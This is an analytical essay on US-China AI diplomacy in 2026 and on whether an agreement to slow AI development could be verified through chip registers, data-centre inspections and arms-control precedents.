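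The incident channel also depends on the other side being able to wait for a message before it retaliates. If China had set its systems to retaliate automatically against cyberattacks, they would respond before anyone in Beijing read the message. The channel is therefore useful against a race to automate decisions only before that race has gone very far.

### What did Shenzhen add?

In a speech on 10 November about his hopes for Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, a more ambitious aim than exchanging views on risks and benefits. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said that the two countries would go on competing but had to avoid misunderstandings. Sharing test methods would help even if neither side trusted the other's results, because a Chinese laboratory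 could run an American test for dangerous hacking skills on its own models in private.

The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and Xi again called for AI to stay under human control. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Eight weeks earlier he had wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was, so his tone has changed. But he did not identify any guardrails, so it is hard to tell whether his policy has changed too.

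The most specific result is the understanding on military AI that Bessent described the next day and called one of the main achievements of the trip. Xinhua's account does not mention it. Beijing may think Xi's words about human control already cover the point, or it may never have agreed to anything so specific. Either way, Washington would have no Chinese promise to quote if it later suspected the People's Liberation Army of automating an attack.

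It is also unclear whether the new dialogue met on time. The talks were still due on 17 November, and neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's remarks to CNBC afterwards, as AsiaOne reported them, mentions a session. Officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. If so, they met the dialogue's first deadline but announced none of the shared testing methods that Bessent had expected.

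Vladimir Putin joined the two leaders in Shenzhen for a three-way summit. They declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. China still rejects three-way talks on cutting nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. It has objected on similar grounds to other limits that would keep a weaker power behind, so it would probably also object to an agreement that froze AI at its present level.

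According to Ng, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were running their countries. But an arrangement that depends on the two men liking each other may not last beyond Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, unless officials below them get into the habit of talking, as Kelly and colleagues recommend. The Geneva channel lasted less than a year.

### Can Xi and Trump want talks and still race?

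Xi's call for human control is mostly consistent with China's build-up of chips, data centres and military AI. China's 2017 AI plan already called for the technology to be safe, reliable and controllable. For the Communist Party, control of AI means above all control by the Party, and Xi can sincerely want that while also wanting a great deal of AI. His call would be evidence of restraint if he gave something up for it, for instance by delaying a Chinese model that had failed a safety test or by telling the army which decisions it may never automate. He has announced no such step to Trump.

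The American position has a similar tension. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, responded to the September agreement by writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Stan adds that the United States has asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. This opposition to global governance is consistent with Bessent's diplomacy as long as the dialogue produces only information. It would contradict that diplomacy if the two countries wanted inspectors, or a limit that also applied to other countries' laboratories.

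The two governments also prefer different forums. China has proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, where it could count on the support of many developing countries. The United States prefers bilateral talks, where its lead gives it more weight. China can accept both. On 28 September it described the dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). This emphasis on advancing AI differs from that of Bessent, who talks about the dialogue mainly as a way to manage risk.

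The two countries can race on AI without breaking anything their leaders have agreed so far. An incident channel does not slow laboratories down. A government that secretly planned to race would agree to one as readily as a government that hoped for restraint, so the other side learns little from the signature about which kind it faces. Bessent made the compatibility with racing fairly clear after Shenzhen, when he said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

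The agreements could still be worth having. In the illustrative game with a 30% chance of disaster, a government had to be about 64% sure that its rival would hold back before it would do the same. Signing an agreement would barely raise that confidence, but how a government behaves afterwards might. If Beijing used the channel to report an embarrassing accident that Washington would not otherwise have discovered, American officials would learn something about China that they could not learn from a summit statement.

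The largest gap in the 2026 agreements is automated AI research, which they do not mention. They cover incidents after they happen and, if Bessent's account is right, the role of people in military operations. Yet the best evidence that people are already handing over work to machines under competitive pressure comes from companies such as Anthropic, and Amodei and his supporters wanted governments to help slow that handover.

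### American voters and the new Congress

Trump is under some pressure at home to do more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, so the idea has supporters on the president's side. In the poll Roussel and colleagues cite, 64% of Americans took a similar position.

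People can agree with a pollster without feeling strongly, however, and few vote on AI alone. A ban in one country also wouldn't bind others, so Trump can answer the campaigners with the argument he uses against guardrails, that China would carry on. The campaigners would need evidence that Xi would accept a ban too, and the public record of three summits contains none.

The Republicans lost control of Congress in the November midterm elections, and Reuters reports that analysts thought Trump went to Shenzhen partly to improve his standing. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. They could ask Anthropic for the evidence it redacted from METR's report, and ask Bessent exactly what Xi agreed to. Since 2023, American law has also required the State Department to give Congress the text of some non-binding arrangements with foreign governments,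 including any that the leaders of the foreign affairs committees request in writing. Congress could use this law to find out whether a written understanding on military AI exists.

Congress could just as easily make coordination harder. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called the three-way summit "a historic embarrassment" and accused Trump of bowing to America's adversaries for a photograph. A senator can favour strict rules for American laboratories and still attack any deal with Xi as weakness. A binding treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block it. Trump can run an incident channel without the Senate's approval, which is one reason diplomacy has produced channels and dialogues rather than limits.

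Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, the issues still unsettled after Shenzhen are tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January, a week after the new Congress convenes. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that progress is much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, and that quick results there could build trust. A farm deal would also help Trump in states where his party has just lost votes. If AI comes up in Miami, the two leaders will probably discuss it between themselves, because the United States has asked the G20 not to discuss it.

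## Could an agreement to slow down be checked?

Trump and Xi have so far agreed to nothing that would allow inspections of data centres. If they agreed to slow AI development, each would want to verify that the other was doing so. With both governments' cooperation, inspectors could already count most AI chips and visit the buildings that hold them. Developing a way to find out what the chips are computing without exposing the owner's secrets would take years of further work.

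Protecting secrets is the harder part of the problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections open enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the country being inspected. In their account, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces in the 1990s because he feared that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to overthrow him, not because he had weapons to hide. The CIA had in fact penetrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took his refusals as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war.

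Coe and Vaynman's model also shows how likely detection must be for a deal to hold. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, a country that could arm in secret keeps the deal as long as

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

In each period, a secret programme costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding. Success would leave the country running it better off by G than if the deal had collapsed. The other side has a chance τ of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides gain from the deal, which is also the most that a cheat can lose.

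Suppose k is 1, λ is 10% and S is 10. Deterring cheating then requires a one-in-three chance of detection if the prize is 50, and an 89% chance if it is 100. Above 110, even certain detection would not deter cheating. A superintelligence that let its owner dominate the world would be a very large prize, but a government that expected to lose control of it would see no prize in it. The more the signatories fear superintelligence, therefore, the less checking a ban on it needs.

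### Missiles, germs and battleships

American and Soviet negotiators found a way round the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could miss these missiles because they travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but then concluded it could not risk letting Soviet inspectors into its most sensitive factories.

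The negotiators settled for giving American inspectors access to one Soviet missile plant, where a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. The United States accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile.

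The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

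Biopreparat could pass off its weapons work as medical because much of the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to limit a weapon without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could watch a battleship under construction for years. They could not limit bombers this way, because a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers. Like a battleship, a large data centre is hard to hide, but the work its chips do is as easy to disguise as a bomber programme.

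Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, thinks arms control with China and Russia is hopeless because they want to overturn the order that the United States calls stability. But the Soviet Union also opposed that order, and it still signed arms control agreements with the United States. Coe and Vaynman argue that good enough monitoring removes the need for trust, so a rival's hostile aims need not prevent a deal.

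### Counting chips and finding data centres

Governments could limit the number of chips, the size of training runs, the automation of AI research, or how people use finished models. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to establish both that a country uses its declared chips as it says and that it has no undeclared ones.

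| What the deal limits | Main ways to check | Available now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Register of chips, satellite images, power records, site visits | Largely | Old chips in small or hidden sites |
| Large training runs | Site visits, devices that record what chips do | Visits yes, devices only in trials | A skilled state could fool the devices |
| Automated research | Records of which model did the work, interviews, whistleblowers | Barely | Research looks like other computing |
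| Deployment | Shared tests, proof that the tested model is the one in use | For public models | Military uses |

A register would track each new chip from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) consider this feasible because so few companies can make the parts. Only three firms, for example, produce the necessary memory. Huawei's chips would be harder to count, because American inspectors would need access to an industry that Beijing is building to escape American pressure.

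Chips already in use are harder to account for. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Beijing would also have to declare any smuggled chips.

Satellites can find the larger data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of cooling as hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night.

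These figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide sites. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 would be larger than Huawei's at Horinger. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than these public methods can, but outsiders don't know how much more.

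### Why a limit on chips weakens

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations, and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages. Then 10,000 chips need

10^26 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

If better methods cut the computing needed to a third, the same chips would finish the run in about 96 days instead of 289, and inspectors who visited twice a year could miss it entirely. Alternatively, the developer could still take 289 days but use only 3,333 chips.

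Researchers have cut the computing needed to train an equally capable model roughly threefold each year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, the run in the example would need 1,111 chips for 289 days after two years, about as many chips as a site with a hospital's cooling could hold. After four years it would need 123 chips, slightly more than one container could hold. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own.

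A treaty could lower its limit every year to keep pace with better methods, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. The treaty could instead restrict the research that produces those methods. The threefold rate comes from years when laboratories could experiment freely with a growing number of chips, so a strict limit on chips would probably lower it somewhat.

### Looking inside the data centre

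*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of declared sites as "currently deployable", although it takes many people and cannot be continuous. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that such access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. But inspectors who walk through a data center learn mainly that the chips are there and running. To learn what the chips are computing, they need the code and data, which are what the laboratory most wants to protect.

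Engineers hope to leave that part of the inspection to machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes one scheme. Equipment in the data centre produces a "cryptographic commitment" for each piece of code and data, a short string that identifies the piece without revealing it. The laboratory later submits the originals to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard together. Software there confirms that the originals match the strings, tests whether the work obeyed the rules, and releases only the result. The tests can also stay secret, so that a laboratory cannot prepare a model just to pass them.

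The recording equipment could be part of the chip, a tap on the cables between chips, or sensors that measure power use to show whether the chips did more work than the laboratory declared. Harack and colleagues expect new functions on chips to take several years. Nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, and Beijing has already alleged that Nvidia's chips pose security risks. External devices might take only months to design, build and install. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

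Parts of the verification process already work on a small scale. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic jointly inspected code, then ran it on private data without exposing the data. He thinks the method is ready for commercial models but is not confident it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

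The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is testing network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. A startup called Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack its devices and publish the results, including the failures. Both accounts come from the companies building the technology, and a rack is far smaller than a data centre. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the tools for deliberately slowing AI development are still missing.

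People who report violations are the most readily available alternative to verification devices. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes nearly ready to use, but the programmes' usefulness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, is a discouraging precedent, and a Chinese engineer who reported a secret project would take a much greater risk than an American one. Automation would weaken this check further, because a laboratory that leaves its research to AI agents has fewer employees who could report a violation.

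No single method has to be perfect. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing is holding back, and needs to be 64% sure before it will hold back too, the threshold in the earlier game with a 30% risk of disaster. If a method catches 30% of cheats and never raises a false alarm, a clean report raises Washington's confidence to about 59%. Clean reports from three such methods raise it to about 74% if the methods are independent. They might not be if the same few officials could deceive all three.

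### Rules on research and use

A limit on automated research would be harder to check than a limit on large training runs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. An agent that writes code for a customer can use the same model and chips as one that writes code for the next model, so measuring power use would not show which work was being done. Amodo suggests a narrower rule, under which a laboratory would prove that the model it uses for internal research has passed agreed tests. This could keep untested models out of that research, but it would not slow the research.

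Governments could instead cap the compute that goes into research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that total compute doubles every six months and that laboratories start by using half of it to make models more capable. To hold that research at its present amount, they would have to cut its share of total compute to about 3% within two years. Inspectors would then need to be able to detect a laboratory secretly diverting another 3%, because that would double its research compute and, in the paper's model, speed up its progress by about 41%.

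Deployment is easier to check when the product is public. American officials can download most of the leading Chinese models and test them without permission. Chinese officials cannot do this with closed American models, so shared tests would require more openness from the United States than from China.

Military use of AI is the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the chances of verifying rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of effort. A human approval step may be only a software setting, which officers could change an hour after inspectors leave. To prove that the step exists, an army would have to show its rival how its command system works, and perhaps how to defeat it. An agreement against automated military decisions would therefore rest largely on trust, even if the two countries could count every chip.

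### A modest deal or a halt?

A modest deal would combine the incident channel with shared tests for dangerous abilities and a renewed promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The most serious complaint is that both countries could keep every promise and still race as fast as before. The nuclear promise would also be almost impossible to check.

Its defenders can reply that these promises need little checking because, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, the prize for breaking them is small. Neither leader has an obvious reason to want a machine that can start a nuclear war, at least while he is confident that his forces could survive an attack and retaliate. Work on shared tests would also give engineers from both countries practice at checking each other's claims. These are good reasons to sign the deal, but they do not answer the complaint, because a deal this easy to keep would do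 little to slow either country down.

At the other extreme, MIRI's draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. It would have banned the training of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of success in making AI safe. Similar proposals go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

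Four proposals specify a ceiling, and the draft's is the lowest, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The highest is 10^27, a thousand times the draft's.

The strongest objection to a halt is that it depends most on the least reliable kind of checking. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in less than three days. The research ban would be even harder to enforce, because a better training method can begin as an idea in someone's notebook. If one government cheated successfully while the other complied, it might gain an irreversible lead.

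Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors would not need to catch the training run, because the unmonitored chips would already be a violation. Sixteen chips, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. They also think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to track through interviews and intelligence work. If a country cheated anyway, the others could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt its project. The reply is persuasive about new chips but much weaker about chips that are already hidden. It also depends on the research ban, because if research kept tripling efficiency each year, after three years the same 16 chips could match that five-year run in about 67 days.

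The draft would also require the United States to give up its lead, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for that does not exist. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding restrictions later, so a modest deal could be the first stage of a halt. But delay would make a halt harder to check. If efficiency tripled every year for five years, the training run that once took 10,000 chips 289 days would take 41 chips the same time. Inspectors might still detect an attempt to go far beyond today's models, but they would have little hope of stopping a country from secretly reproducing today's models.
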